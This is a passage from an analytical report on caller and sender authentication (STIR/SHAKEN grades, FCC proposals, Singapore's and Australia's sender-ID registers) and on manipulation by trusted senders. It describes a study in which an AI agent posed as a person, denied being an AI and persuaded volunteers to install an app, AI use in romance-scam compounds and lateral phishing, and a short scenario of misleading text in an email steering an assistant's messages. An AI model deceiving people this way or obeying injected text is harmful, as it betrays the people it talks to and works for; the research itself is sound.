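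Calls that show an invalid number are a cleaner test, because nobody can have a verified right to a number that doesn't exist. In the first half of 2025, TNS found that certain top carriers had given an A-level attestation to about 8 per cent of these calls, while other carriers had given one to 57 per cent.

Some of this comes from honest confusion. A clinic may get its number from one phone company and place calls through another, which has no record of the assignment. Or it may buy service from a reseller, so the company that puts its calls onto the network knows the reseller but not the clinic. Under the technical standard, each company decides what counts as a legitimate right to a number, so one will give such calls a B or C while another will take the customer's word and give an A.

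The reason is also partly financial. Phone companies earn more when they carry more calls, so a company that turns away dubious customers or gives them low grades may lose business to one that does neither.

The FCC is inconsistent about which of these matters more. In its 2026 proposals, it calls the lack of specific rules the "primary cause" of improper grades, and soon afterwards calls the presence of bad companies the "main driver". The difference matters because clearer rules would help a company that is unsure how to grade the clinic's calls, but not one that sells As to swindlers knowing it shouldn't.

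Low grades can also harm legitimate callers. Convo, which lets deaf people make phone calls through sign-language interpreters, told the FCC that its users' calls may get a C and that phone companies may then block them or mark them as spam. As companies become stricter about giving As, more legitimate callers will face this problem unless they have a practical way to prove their right to a number.

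### Have unwanted calls fallen?

The law requires the FCC to report every three years on how well call signing works. The first report, in 2022, judged it by how well it authenticates caller ID, according to comments from the trade groups INCOMPAS and CCA (2025). Before the second report, the FCC asked whether to judge it instead by its effect on forged or illegal calls, according to Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2025). The first standard is easier to meet, since a system can verify signatures perfectly without reducing the number of scam calls.

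Companies and groups that responded mostly complained about gaps. According to TransNexus' summary of the responses, *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*, eight blamed old stretches of network and five blamed improper A grades. The FCC's second report, published in 2025, acknowledged that improper grades were a problem and found that they contribute to mistakes in blocking and labelling calls, because screening software relies on the grades. It also credited signing with helping investigators trace calls and giving screening software more information. In *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty* (May 2026), Trusty blamed uneven results on companies' inconsistent adherence to the rules.

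Complaints to the FCC offer some indirect evidence about the calls themselves:

| Year | Forged caller ID | Sales calls to numbers on the Do Not Call list | Automated or recorded calls, and junk faxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 53,763 | 92,043 | 38,657 |
| 2021 | 57,075 | 97,677 | 46,189 |
| 2022 | 39,744 | 70,753 | 39,436 |
| 2023 | 31,594 | 57,917 | 31,042 |
| 2024 | 29,180 | 73,028 | 33,137 |

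Complaints about forged caller ID fell by almost half between 2021, when the main signing requirement took effect, and 2024. The other two kinds of complaint fell by only about a quarter. In 2024, complaints about forgery fell again while the others rose. This pattern is consistent with signing having made forgery harder and unwanted callers having switched to real numbers.

Complaint counts are weak evidence, though. One complaint can be counted in several categories, people may tire of complaining, and most people cannot tell whether a number is forged. The FCC also introduced other measures in these years, including rules on call blocking and a database in which phone companies must describe how they prevent illegal robocalls.

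Signing has probably reduced some kinds of forgery, but nobody has shown that it caused a fall in unwanted calls overall. The call-blocking company YouMail estimated that Americans received 125.2 million robocalls a day in January 2026, 18 per cent fewer than a year earlier, according to Briefly's *Robocalls drop month-over-month and year-over-year in January* (2026). That total includes welcome calls such as payment reminders. Compared with December, reminders fell by 11 per cent, but scam and unwanted sales calls fell by only 4 per cent. In late 2025, INCOMPAS and CCA still described illegal robocalls as persistently high.

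### Callers who use real numbers

A caller can get an A without forging anything. The National Consumer Law Center and two other groups pointed out in comments to the FCC that callers can rent numbers for temporary use (NCLC, 2026). If a phone company rents a number to a swindler and has checked his identity, it can correctly give his calls an A, just as the fraudster who registers bank-alerts.example passes every email check. When complaints about the number pile up, the swindler can rent another.

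The same is true of someone who uses conversational agents to persuade people by phone. The FCC lists AI robocalls that mimic real conversation among the new trends that concern it. It reports that calls to American mobile phones cost less than a cent a minute wholesale. At that price, phone charges would be less than 14 cents for a 14-minute conversation, the median length in the text experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

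Screening software may have more trouble with calls from agents that can hold a conversation than with ordinary robocalls. An industry code of conduct that the FCC cites suggests that phone companies watch for customers with many very short calls, a low average call length and a low share of answered calls. These are signs of a recording that most people hang up on. An agent that keeps people talking for 15 minutes would look more like a normal business on the first two measures.

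In February 2024 the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under American law, so callers who use them generally need the recipient's consent, whatever authentication grade their calls receive. To enforce this against a dishonest campaign group, the FCC would first have to find it.

### Finding the caller afterwards

The best case for signing is its use in tracing suspicious calls. When someone reports one, the Industry Traceback Group asks the recipient's phone company where the call came from. Each company names the one before it, until the group reaches the company where the call began or can trace the call no further. Investigators once needed a separate subpoena for each step. Since January 2024, phone companies have had to answer within 24 hours.

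A signature can shorten the search because it identifies the company that signed the call. If the call began with that company, investigators can go almost straight to it, even if the grade is wrong. A false A is also evidence that the company broke the rules. Signatures are least useful for calls that crossed an old network, which investigators must still trace back one company at a time, and for calls from abroad, where the signer may know only which foreign company passed on the call.

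In 2024 the group began 3,606 traces of suspected illegal robocalls. It also began 1,408 traces of live calls, more than twice as many as the year before. The traces identified 714 phone companies, 275 of them new to the group. In 69 per cent of completed traces, the company where the call began warned the caller or cut them off, down from 84 per cent in 2023.

There are only a few thousand traces a year, compared with more than 100 million robocalls a day, but a single trace can expose the source of a campaign of millions of calls. The response to a trace matters more than the number of traces. Federal authorities collected no fines or penalties for illegal robocalls in 2024. FCC records also show that other phone companies kept accepting one company's scam calls even after learning about them through repeated traces.

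Regulators can cut off a phone company faster than they can fine a caller. In September 2026 the FCC (2026) gave American networks two days to block all calls from 14 companies that had broken its robocall rules. In November it did the same to eight more companies that had failed to answer requests to trace calls, according to Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026).

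This approach looks promising because a few companies seem to carry most of the bad traffic. ZipDX, a conferencing company whose chief executive campaigns against robocalls, estimated from calls it had analysed that 25 carriers account for 80 per cent of illegal calls and 45 account for 90 per cent. Almost 11,000 companies are registered in the FCC's database. If the estimate is right, regulators could remove most illegal calls, at least for a while, by acting against fewer than one company in 200. But the people behind a banned company can open another, and the Industry Traceback Group has found clusters of companies that appear to be the same business under different names.

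### What the FCC has proposed and what it has adopted

The FCC's proposals of May 2026 cover both the grades and the companies that give them. The FCC would write the definitions of A, B and C into its own rules and ban improper grades. A company could give an A only if it had assigned the number to the customer itself, or if the customer presented a digital certificate from the company that had. Under this rule, Lingo could not have given an A based on its customer's word. The clinic could earn an A while calling through a different company by presenting the certificate.

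The FCC also proposes to ban phone companies from accepting unsigned calls over internet-based connections and from deliberately routing calls over old networks that strip signatures. TNS describes related proposals that would require phone companies to upgrade their old networks or authenticate calls on them in another way.

Other proposals concern upstream providers, the companies from which a phone company receives calls. A phone company must now take reasonable steps to ensure that its upstream providers are not sending it a high volume of illegal traffic. The FCC proposes to extend this duty to any volume of illegal traffic and to specify the steps. The phone company would have to find out who owns and runs an upstream provider, speak to one of those people, check the provider's record with regulators and watch its traffic for suspicious patterns. It would have to refuse or end service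 if it had good reason to think the provider was likely to send illegal calls.

This would put the burden on companies that can see the traffic and already have contracts with one another. If they all applied the rules, swindlers would also find it hard to evade them by moving from one careless partner to the next. But the FCC asks whether swindlers could get around the rules by using chains of shell companies or mixing illegal calls with legal ones.

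The FCC also asks whether better grades would justify a ban on blocking A-level calls or labelling them as spam. A ban would help honest businesses whose calls go unanswered because software mislabels them as spam. It would also make an A far more valuable to scammers and remove the recipient's main protection against providers that sign calls carelessly.

As of early December 2026, the proposals on grades and upstream providers had not been adopted. On 19 November the FCC adopted stricter rules on which internet phone companies may obtain American numbers directly (Telecompaper, *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*). That day's vote also bars several Chinese telecom firms from direct access (Phillips, 2026, *Fed up with robocalls?*). These rules may make it harder for some swindlers to get numbers, but they do not change what a company must check before it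 gives a call an A. A separate FCC proposal would require phone companies to display a verified caller's name whenever they show that a call has an A.

### Canada, France and the United Kingdom

Canada also requires phone companies to sign calls on their internet-based networks. In December 2025 its regulator stopped asking for progress reports from companies that had already filed at least four, and said it would make targeted inquiries instead, according to Mondaq's *CRTC replaces semi-annual STIR/SHAKEN reports with targeted inquiries*.

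Since October 2024, France has gone further by requiring phone companies to cut off calls that show a French number they cannot authenticate, with some exceptions. American phone companies may still connect unsigned calls, so scammers lose little by avoiding signatures. The harm done by a rule like France's depends on how many legitimate calls arrive unsigned, so the United States could not simply copy it while nearly half the calls in TransNexus's sample have no signature.

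The British regulator, Ofcom, decided in February 2024 not to require signing for the time being. It has concentrated instead on making phone companies block calls from abroad that show a British number. The companies can do this without signatures because they can see that the call came from a foreign network. The rule has to allow for British travellers calling home on their mobiles, and it does not stop scammers who forge a number from inside the country.

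## Do registers of approved business senders stop impersonation or move it?

Businesses often send text messages under a name, such as "BankExample", instead of a number. Phone networks have traditionally let senders choose almost any name, and phones group texts by that name, so a scammer's text from "BankExample" can appear directly below the bank's real messages. *About the register*, from the Australian communications regulator ACMA, shows this happening with texts impersonating the postal service.

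Several countries now run registers of these names, which the industry calls sender IDs. An organisation proves its identity and reserves the names it wants to use. Phone companies then use the register as a national allowlist, blocking or labelling texts sent under unregistered names.

The customer can see from a registered name which organisation sent the text. A phone call with a correct A grade gives her less information. If she doesn't recognise the number, she must still take the caller's word that he works for her bank.

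Registers don't cover texts from ordinary mobile numbers, a gap the trade publication Commsrisk notes in Singapore's register. A scammer can still buy a SIM card and write "This is your bank" in the message. Recipients generally cannot reply to a text sent under a name instead of a number, so a conversational agent would have to move them to another channel, such as a website or a messaging app.

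### How Singapore's register works

Singapore has the longest record. Its telecoms regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), started a pilot in August 2021 and a voluntary register in March 2022. Networks blocked texts that misused a registered name, and more than 120 organisations had joined by August 2022, according to IMDA (2022). Scammers could still use the name of any organisation that had not joined.

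Since 31 January 2023, every organisation that texts Singapore mobile numbers under a name has had to register that name. Phone companies now replace any unregistered name with "Likely-SCAM". SGNIC, the IMDA subsidiary that runs the register, gives out names on a first-come, first-served basis. All of the country's retail banks have registered theirs, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Combating Fixed Deposit Scams*. Commsrisk reported that the regulator planned to switch from labelling unregistered senders' texts to blocking them after July 2023, but the police were still describing labels in December 2024.

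### Scams by text message

The regulator's best-known result comes from the period when registration was voluntary. IMDA's *Enhanced measures against scam SMS* reports that text scams fell by 64 per cent between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022. However, the regulator had hurried to set up the register because of a surge in these scams, and surges often subside on their own.

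Comparing the second quarter of 2022 with the whole of 2021 gives a much smaller fall. About 10 per cent of Singapore's 23,933 scam cases in 2021 began with a text, or roughly 600 a quarter. In the second quarter of 2022, the share was about 8 per cent. If that quarter had half of the 13,576 cases from the first six months of the year, about 540 scams began with a text, about a tenth fewer than in an average quarter of 2021.

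The figures since 2021 are more favourable. Police counted roughly 2,400 scams that began with a text in 2021 and 1,285 in 2024, while the total number of scams more than doubled. The share that began with a text fell from about 10 per cent to 2.5 per cent.

In 2025 the number fell again, to 450. The register can't easily explain this second drop, because it was compulsory throughout both years. The digital ministry (MDDI, 2026) credits new anti-scam measures and tougher enforcement against the misuse of SIM cards. This is plausible, since the register doesn't cover texts from ordinary SIM cards.

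### Did total scams fall?

Total cases rose for two years after registration became compulsory, then fell sharply. These figures come from the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*:

| Year | State of the register | Scam cases | Losses (S$ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Pilot from August | 23,933 | 632.0 |
| 2022 | Voluntary from March | 31,728 | 660.7 |
| 2023 | Compulsory from 31 January | 46,563 | 651.8 |
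| 2024 | Compulsory | 51,501 | 1,112.4 |
| 2025 | Compulsory | 37,308 | 913.1 |

Losses are a poor guide to the register's effect because a few victims can account for much of the total. The Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scams and Cybercrime Brief 2024* reports that four cases made up S$237.9 million of the 2024 total.

Scammers who gave up texting could account for only a small part of the rise in cases. If texts had kept their 10 per cent share of scams, about 5,150 would have begun with a text in 2024, roughly 3,900 more than police counted. Over the same three years, scams through all other channels rose by about 28,700. Even if all 3,900 had moved to other channels, they would explain less than a seventh of that increase, and a register of text senders could not have affected the rest.

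If scammers had simply kept moving from texts to other channels, those channels should have grown in 2025, when text scams fell fastest. Most of them shrank:

| How the scammer first made contact | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messaging apps | 15,145 | 9,355 | −38% |
| Social media | 14,991 | 10,448 | −30% |
| Phone calls | 6,739 | 5,477 | −19% |
| Online shopping platforms | 5,079 | 3,804 | −25% |
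| Text messages | 1,285 | 450 | −65% |
| Email | 792 | 934 | +18% |

Email scams rose by only 142 cases, while text scams fell by 835. The decline in scams continued into 2026. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) reports 14.4 per cent fewer cases and 17.9 per cent lower losses in the first half of the year than in the same months of 2025.

These totals cannot rule out displacement, because a large fall for other reasons could hide a smaller movement between channels. The counts by channel may also be somewhat unreliable. Phones show texts and some internet messages in the same app, so victims may not know which kind they received.

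### Impersonators who changed channels

The clearest evidence of displacement comes from scammers who had long posed as Singapore's Land Transport Authority, telling drivers that they owed money and sending them to a fake payment page. These scams "decreased significantly" after registration became compulsory, but the criminals then "pivoted to other means", according to the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Phishing Scams And Usage Of Online Messaging Channels* (2024). Police received at least 17 reports in the first 19 days of December 2024, with losses of at least S$33,000. More than half involved online messaging such as Apple's iMessage or RCS, the internet-based successor to texting used by Google Messages.

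The register does not cover these services, though their messages appear beside ordinary texts. Scammers also found that if they gave a group chat the same name as a registered sender, some phones would place it with the organisation's real messages, recreating the flaw the register was meant to fix.

By November 2025 police had seen more than 120 cases in which scammers used these services to pose as SingPost, the postal company, according to MHA's *Issuance of Implementation Directives to Apple and Google* (2025). The police ordered Apple and Google to block or filter accounts and group chats that used the names of government agencies, and to hide unknown senders' profile names or show them less prominently than the phone numbers. Blocking government names does nothing for a private company such as SingPost, but making profile names less visible helps anyone a stranger might impersonate.

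Scammers adapted again by making the false claim in the message itself. In the first half of 2026, police were still seeing iMessages in which scammers posed as courier companies with an undelivered parcel, writing from overseas numbers or email addresses made of random characters. A rule about displayed names can't prevent this, although an alert reader has a better chance of noticing the strange address.

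Phone scams are a more ambiguous case. Since July 2024, Singapore's government agencies have sent their texts under the single name "gov.sg". In 2025, scams in which someone posed as an official more than doubled, from 1,504 to 3,363, and losses reached S$242.9 million. Most began with a call from a supposed bank or insurance employee, who passed the victim to a supposed official. The fake official accused the victim of money laundering and demanded a transfer to a "safety account".

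Fraud may have moved from texts to calls, but the two kinds need different skills. A fake parcel notice works with one careless click, while these callers may have to keep a frightened person talking until she moves her savings. There is no evidence that the same gangs switched. Cases of these phone scams also fell, from 1,772 in the first half of 2025 to 1,363 in the first half of 2026.

The phone scams are closer to what a conversational agent could do at scale. In 81.8 per cent of all scam cases in 2025, victims made the transfers themselves, usually because a scammer had persuaded them to. A register that makes parcel texts harder to fake does not prevent most of this persuasion.

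### What else changed in Singapore

Singapore introduced so many measures in these years that nobody can isolate the register's effect on the totals. Around the time registration became compulsory, phone companies were also blocking foreign calls that displayed a Singapore number. IMDA reports that such calls fell by 97 per cent, from about 700 million in the first nine months of 2022 to 18 million in the same months of 2023. Networks also blocked known scam texts and malicious links.

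In June 2024 Singapore issued codes of practice that require large online services to act against scams. Scam cases on the covered services fell by 36.5 per cent in 2025. Police disrupted more than 105,000 scam-related mobile lines that year, and more than 270,000 subscribers chose to block texts from abroad. The major banks also stopped texting one-time passwords for card payments to customers who could use a digital token.

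A better test would compare Singapore with a similar country that introduced the other measures but no register. Without that comparison, the Land Transport Authority case is more informative than the national totals, because the register protected the authority's name and police recorded what the impersonators did next. The case suggests that registers reduce impersonation by text, and that some impersonators move to the nearest channel without a register.

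### Newer registers in Australia and Ireland

Ireland's regulator, ComReg, began labelling texts from unregistered names "Likely Scam" in July 2025. Australia's compulsory register followed on 1 July 2026. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), an Australian business can register only a name that matches its business name, company name, trade mark or domain. This should make it hard for a scammer to claim a well-known brand, but he could still set up a company and legitimately register its name as a sender.

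Australian phone companies replace unregistered sender names with "Unverified" and group all these messages in one thread. The companies face penalties of up to A$250,000 for each breach, according to ACMA's *SMS Sender ID Register goes live to help protect Australians from scams* (2026). The regulator chose to label messages rather than block them while businesses are still registering, and it acknowledges that an unverified message may be legitimate. Appointment reminders from a small clinic that has not registered may therefore appear in the same thread as fake bank alerts.

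The register held more than 17,000 names shortly before the launch, according to ACMA's *Some text messages to look different from 1 July* (2026). Australians lost nearly A$18 million to text scams in 2025, which is a baseline for later years, but the register has not yet operated for a full year, only five months. The only early result is from the voluntary pilot, which ACMA (2025) said was disrupting scams that impersonated some of the brands involved, without saying by how much.

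### Verified names on calls and logos on emails

Branded calling applies the same idea to phone calls. A business proves its identity, and the recipient's phone displays the business's name, sometimes with a logo and the reason for the call. Under an FCC proposal from October 2025, whenever an American customer's phone showed that a call had an A-level attestation, meaning that the caller had a right to the number, it would also show a verified name. The name would be only as reliable as the company that checked it, and the New Hampshire calls show that such checks can fail badly.

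Singapore's banks can verify their calls to customers without relying on the phone network. When an employee calls a customer, the bank's app sends the customer a notification confirming that the call is real. A scammer who can forge the bank's number cannot send that notification, but the customer must notice that it is missing. The police also plan to pilot a single, recognisable prefix for their calls to the public, and the government is considering verified caller names.

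BIMI (Brand Indicators for Message Identification), an email standard, lets a company display its logo beside its messages if it has a DMARC policy of "quarantine" or "reject". Gmail also requires a certificate showing that the company has a right to the logo, and adds a blue tick if the certificate is based on a registered trademark. A fraudster who owns bank-alerts.example can pass DMARC but would struggle to get a certificate for the bank's logo. In 2023, however, a scammer got a fake UPS email into Gmail with the company's logo and a blue tick, and Google tightened its authentication requirements in response.

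These marks could do harm if readers took proof of identity as proof of honesty. Vaidya, Votipka and colleagues tested a similar mark in *Does Being Verified Make You More Credible?* (2019). They showed people tweets from unfamiliar accounts with or without Twitter's verification badge, which then meant Twitter had confirmed who owned the account. The badge had no significant effect on people's willingness to share a tweet or act on it.

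That is mildly reassuring about strangers with verified names, such as a campaign group that registers its name and logo. It applies less to a bank's logo, because customers already know and trust the bank. If a criminal gains control of the bank's real account, his messages will carry the bank's registered name and logo.

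## What happens when a trusted sender does the persuading?

A sender check does not stop a manipulator whom the recipient already accepts. A stranger can befriend her before he asks for anything. A criminal can take over a colleague's mailbox or phone her using a copy of her son's voice. A campaign, a company or a friend's AI assistant can try to change her opinions from its usual account without breaking any rule.

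### Strangers who become friends

In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger builds a friendship or romance over weeks of messages, then steers the victim towards a fake investment. Once the victim has replied and saved the scammer's number, an allowlist lets the scammer's later messages through.

For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed five victims and 145 insiders from these operations, which often run from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, most of whom had been trafficked. The other 30 included managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

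Workers first message large numbers of strangers, often pretending to have the wrong number, and drop anyone who seems poor or sceptical. They chat with the rest every day, following a script, and move them to encrypted apps where the original platform's safeguards no longer apply. Once a target trusts the worker, senior staff take over, show her fake profits and press her to invest more. One victim refused to invest for a long time. The scammer praised this caution, apologised for any discomfort and kept talking about their future together.

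In one Myanmar division of about 300 people, 87 per cent of the staff worked on making contact and building trust. This work consists of scripted text conversations, which a conversational agent could take over. The figure covers only that division, though insiders consistently said that low-level workers did these two jobs.

All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported daily use of ChatGPT, mainly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. The researchers heard of no operation that had fully automated the trust-building. Insiders said that trafficked workers still cost less than AI, though that may change as AI gets cheaper.

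### A week with an AI friend

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an AI agent could build this kind of trust. They told 22 volunteers, mostly from a university community, that they would chat on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days. The volunteers did not know that one partner was a person and the other was an agent built on two commercial language models. The agent had an invented life story, made small typing errors, waited before replying and denied being an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, as a stand-in for a fraudulent investment platform.

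The agent persuaded 46 per cent of the volunteers to install its app, compared with 18 per cent for the human partners. Volunteers also rated the agent as more trustworthy and sent it at least 70 per cent of their messages. A gap in overall trust this large would rarely arise by chance if the partners were equally trusted (p = 0.007).

The difference in compliance is much less certain, because only about ten people installed the agent's app and about four installed the human's. Every volunteer had both partners, so the comparison depends on those who installed only one of the apps. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the agent's, six people installed only the agent's and nobody installed only the human's. Equally persuasive partners would produce a split that uneven about 3 per cent of the time. If nobody installed both apps, the split was ten to four, and chance would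 produce one at least that uneven about 18 per cent of the time.

The design also leaves other explanations open. The agent recommended a productivity app, which it had already mentioned two days earlier, while the humans recommended a puzzle app. The human partners had six hours of training and chatted as part of their regular jobs, so they were not comparable to experienced scammers. Both partners presented themselves as members of the study team, so in effect they had an introduction from the university, which a scammer would lack.

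The experiment is good evidence that an agent can pass as a person for a week and win a stranger's trust. It does not show that agents outperform professional scammers, or that anything like 46 per cent of people would hand over their savings. Because the volunteers had agreed to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, it also does not cover the first few messages, when many targets stop replying and when a sender check takes effect.

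After learning that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. The researchers attributed this to hindsight. It may also mean that people could detect the AI when they had a reason to look and a human partner to compare it with, but a real victim usually has neither.

Software did no better at spotting the danger. The researchers used a language model to write 250 week-long dialogues covering contact and trust-building, then ran them through filters from Meta, OpenAI and Google. The filters flagged 2.0, 18.8 and 1.6 per cent of them, respectively, but every flag was for something innocent, such as an affectionate joke that OpenAI's filter classed as harassment. The researchers therefore put the true detection rate at zero. Meta's filter did catch 97.6 per cent of a set of tax scams, which rely on threats and urgency.

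These filters checked one message at a time, and the dialogues were synthetic. The researchers suggest that software tracking a whole relationship might detect intimacy that grows unusually fast, followed by talk of money. Until money comes up, though, a scammer's messages may look no different from a friend's.

### Two years of useful work

Scammers in these compounds invent a personality, whereas the person or group behind the XZ Utils backdoor built a record of real work, which is harder to dismiss as a trick.

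XZ Utils is free compression software that many Linux systems include. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending its volunteer maintainer, Lasse Collin, useful improvements. In 2022 several other accounts complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to share the work. These accounts had little history, and many investigators suspect they were Sybil identities. Collin gradually gave Jia Tan more responsibility, including the power to publish new versions.

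In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version of XZ Utils with a backdoor that would have let whoever held a secret key run commands on affected servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it about a month later while investigating why logins on a test system were taking half a second too long. By then it had mainly reached test versions of the major Linux systems.

Jia Tan would have passed every sender check, because the account belonged to a known contributor, had the maintainer's approval and signed the releases with the expected key. Someone who had read two years of the account's work before February 2024 would have had good reason to trust it.

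A good record is evidence of honesty only to the extent that dishonest people are less likely to have one. Usually they are, because most swindlers will not spend two years fixing someone else's software. If an AI agent can do the fixing and the friendly correspondence, more swindlers may find it worthwhile, and a maintainer could then infer less from the same record.

### Messages from a colleague's real account

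A criminal who takes over an account gets its good record without spending time building one. If he gets into an accountant's mailbox, his emails pass SPF, DKIM and DMARC and come from an address her colleagues know. He can also read her old correspondence and reply in an existing conversation about a real invoice.

Lateral phishing is phishing sent from a colleague's compromised account. In *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (2019), Ho, Cidon and colleagues studied 113 million emails sent by employees of 92 organisations. About one in seven of the randomly sampled organisations had suffered at least one such attack within seven months. The researchers estimated that 11 per cent of the attackers then captured at least one more account in the same organisation.

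Those attacks predate capable language models. Malloy and Tegawende's *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) describes a more recent study of about 9,000 people at a large university, which found that lateral phishing emails written by AI worked as well as those written by communications professionals. This matters because a professional's time is expensive. A thief with a hundred stolen mailboxes could not study them all himself, but an agent could read each one and imitate its owner. The study compared AI with human writers, so it does not show how much a colleague's address adds to an email's success. Researchers could measure that by sending the same emails from inside and outside an organisation.

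Employers can look for changes in how an account behaves. Ho and colleagues' detector flagged emails that went to an unusual group of recipients, used wording typical of phishing and linked to a rarely visited site. It raised fewer than four false alarms per million emails. But such a detector is unlikely to catch an agent that continues an existing conversation and asks only for a change of bank details, because the agent writes to the usual person and includes no link.

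### Cloned voices and faces

A criminal who cannot get into someone's account may be able to imitate that person elsewhere. In January 2024 a finance employee in Hong Kong joined a video call with what appeared to be several familiar colleagues, including the chief financial officer, and then transferred about HK$200 million (US$25.6 million). The colleagues were prerecorded deepfakes, which are AI-made imitations of real people. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (Ashraf, 2026) describes how an email prepared the employee for the call and text messages followed it. Authenticating the email could not have shown who was on the video call.

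Looking and listening more carefully is a poor defence against deepfakes. Ashraf cites a meta-analysis in which people identified them correctly about 55.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. An employee on an urgent call with someone who appears to be her boss may well do worse.

With a call-back, the employee doesn't have to judge the voice. She ends the call and rings the chief financial officer on a number she already had, not one from the suspicious message. This works because forging caller ID changes only what her phone displays, so when she dials the number herself, the call goes to whoever holds it. A call-back can still fail if the criminal has persuaded the phone company to transfer the officer's number to him. Ashraf predicts that criminals will increasingly intercept call-backs and answer them in cloned voices, but offers this as a hypothesis for others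 to test.

Embarrassment may be a greater obstacle than interception. The Hong Kong transfer was supposedly confidential, and Ashraf notes that interrupting the meeting to check the participants' identities would have seemed unprofessional. A company can reduce the awkwardness by requiring a call-back for every large payment, whoever asks for the payment, so that employees don't have to accuse anyone.

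An agreed code word helps where a call-back cannot, such as when a son says he has lost his phone and is calling from a stranger's. In December 2024 the FBI advised families to choose one. But the son may forget the word under stress, and a worried parent may give it away by prompting the caller. If the family agreed on it by text message, a thief who takes over one of their accounts can look it up. Choosing the word in person and replacing it after use is safer. The case for call-backs and code words rests more on how these frauds work than on trials.

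Call-backs and code words don't protect someone from a scammer she knows only as an online friend. If she calls him back, he answers, and he knows any code word they have agreed on. The call can confirm that she has reached the same person as before, but not that he is who he says he is. Gressel and colleagues found that scam compounds routinely used face-swapping software on short video calls to reassure targets.

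### Persuaders who break no rules

A political campaign can persuade people under its own name and from its own account. In August 2026 Club for Growth, a conservative group that campaigns on economic policy, asked the FCC to let callers use artificial or prerecorded voices, including AI-generated ones, in non-commercial political calls to mobile phones without the recipient's prior consent. The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) opened the request to public comment. Granting the request would loosen the consent rule that the FCC unanimously applied to AI-generated voices in 2024.

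The exemption would apply to political callers in general. According to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026), the group proposed the same conditions that already apply to non-commercial prerecorded calls to home landlines. A caller could ring the same number at most three times in 30 days, and would have to keep a do-not-call list and offer an automated way to opt out.

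Club for Growth argues that the consent rule suppresses political speech and that the FCC already exempts some calls to mobile phones, such as those about package deliveries. It also says that AI calls would help groups reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate, as Swenson reports in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). Some laws against deception and voter intimidation would still apply, but Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Swenson that campaigns would use the technology to deceive voters when the harm would be greatest. Anna Gomez, an FCC commissioner, also opposed the request.

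The FCC could have ruled in late October, in time for the midterm elections on 3 November. On 30 October the privacy group EPIC was still urging it to refuse, and no ruling had been reported by early December.

Unlike the sender checks used against fraud, consent lets the recipient refuse callers who are honest about who they are. If the FCC grants the exemption, she can refuse a group only after it has called her. The three-call limit applies to each caller separately, so 20 groups could call her 60 times in a month. The case for the exemption is stronger for a short recorded reminder about polling hours than for an agent that can argue with her for 15 minutes, but the request covers AI-generated voices without distinguishing between the two.

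Callers may also find other ways to reach people without their consent. In the same notice, the FCC asks about a separate petition on systems in which a person clicks "send" to dispatch thousands of texts an hour. The petitioner wants the FCC to treat these systems as automatic diallers, which the robocall law restricts.

Companies have a similar opportunity when customers come to them. A shop's assistant can recommend the products with the highest profit margin, and a general-purpose chatbot can favour its owner's politics. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, occasional covert remarks on one political issue had little effect. The result is weaker evidence about shopping, where the customer has raised the subject and wants a recommendation.

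### When a friend's assistant writes the message

A friend can knowingly send a message from their own account that contains arguments they didn't think of. Suppose a woman asks her brother how he plans to vote on a local tax. He tells his AI assistant to write a friendly reply, glances at the draft and sends it. She gives the arguments the weight she would give her brother's opinion, though the assistant may have chosen them.

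An assistant can also change what its user thinks. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side, and both their posts and their answers in a later survey leaned towards that side. The experiment did not follow the posts to the writers' friends, so it does not show how far such a slant would spread.

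A slant in a widely used assistant could reach someone through many friends at once. If five of them make the same point about the tax, she may take it as five independent opinions when they all used the same assistant. Authentication cannot reveal this, because each message comes from the friend's account. Labeling the messages as AI-assisted might not change much either, since labels made no significant difference to persuasion in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues.

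If an assistant sends messages without asking its owner, an outsider who can feed it misleading text, for example in an email it reads, may be able to influence what it writes to the owner's contacts. The outsider would then have some of the benefits of account takeover without stealing a password.

### Does accountable identity make these attacks too expensive?

Defenders of sender checks can reply that no check has to stop every attack. If senders need an identity that someone can trace and that takes effort to replace, attacks cost more and carry more risk. Leaving aside labour, an attack pays when:

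chance of success × gain > cost of the identity + chance of punishment × penalty

An identity costs too little to matter much in large frauds. Gressel and colleagues report that scammers often set up social media and dating profiles with identities costing $70 to $100, and that victims frequently lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. A scammer who pays $100 for each identity and takes $50,000 from each victim recovers the cost of the identities if one in 500 succeeds.

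The same $100 would be a serious obstacle to political persuasion if each identity could reach only a few people. Suppose a campaign values a changed vote at $50 and wins over 5% of the people it talks to. Each conversation is then worth $2.50, so the campaign needs 40 conversations to recover the $100. A limit on how many strangers one identity may contact could therefore deter mass persuasion even where it would not deter fraud.

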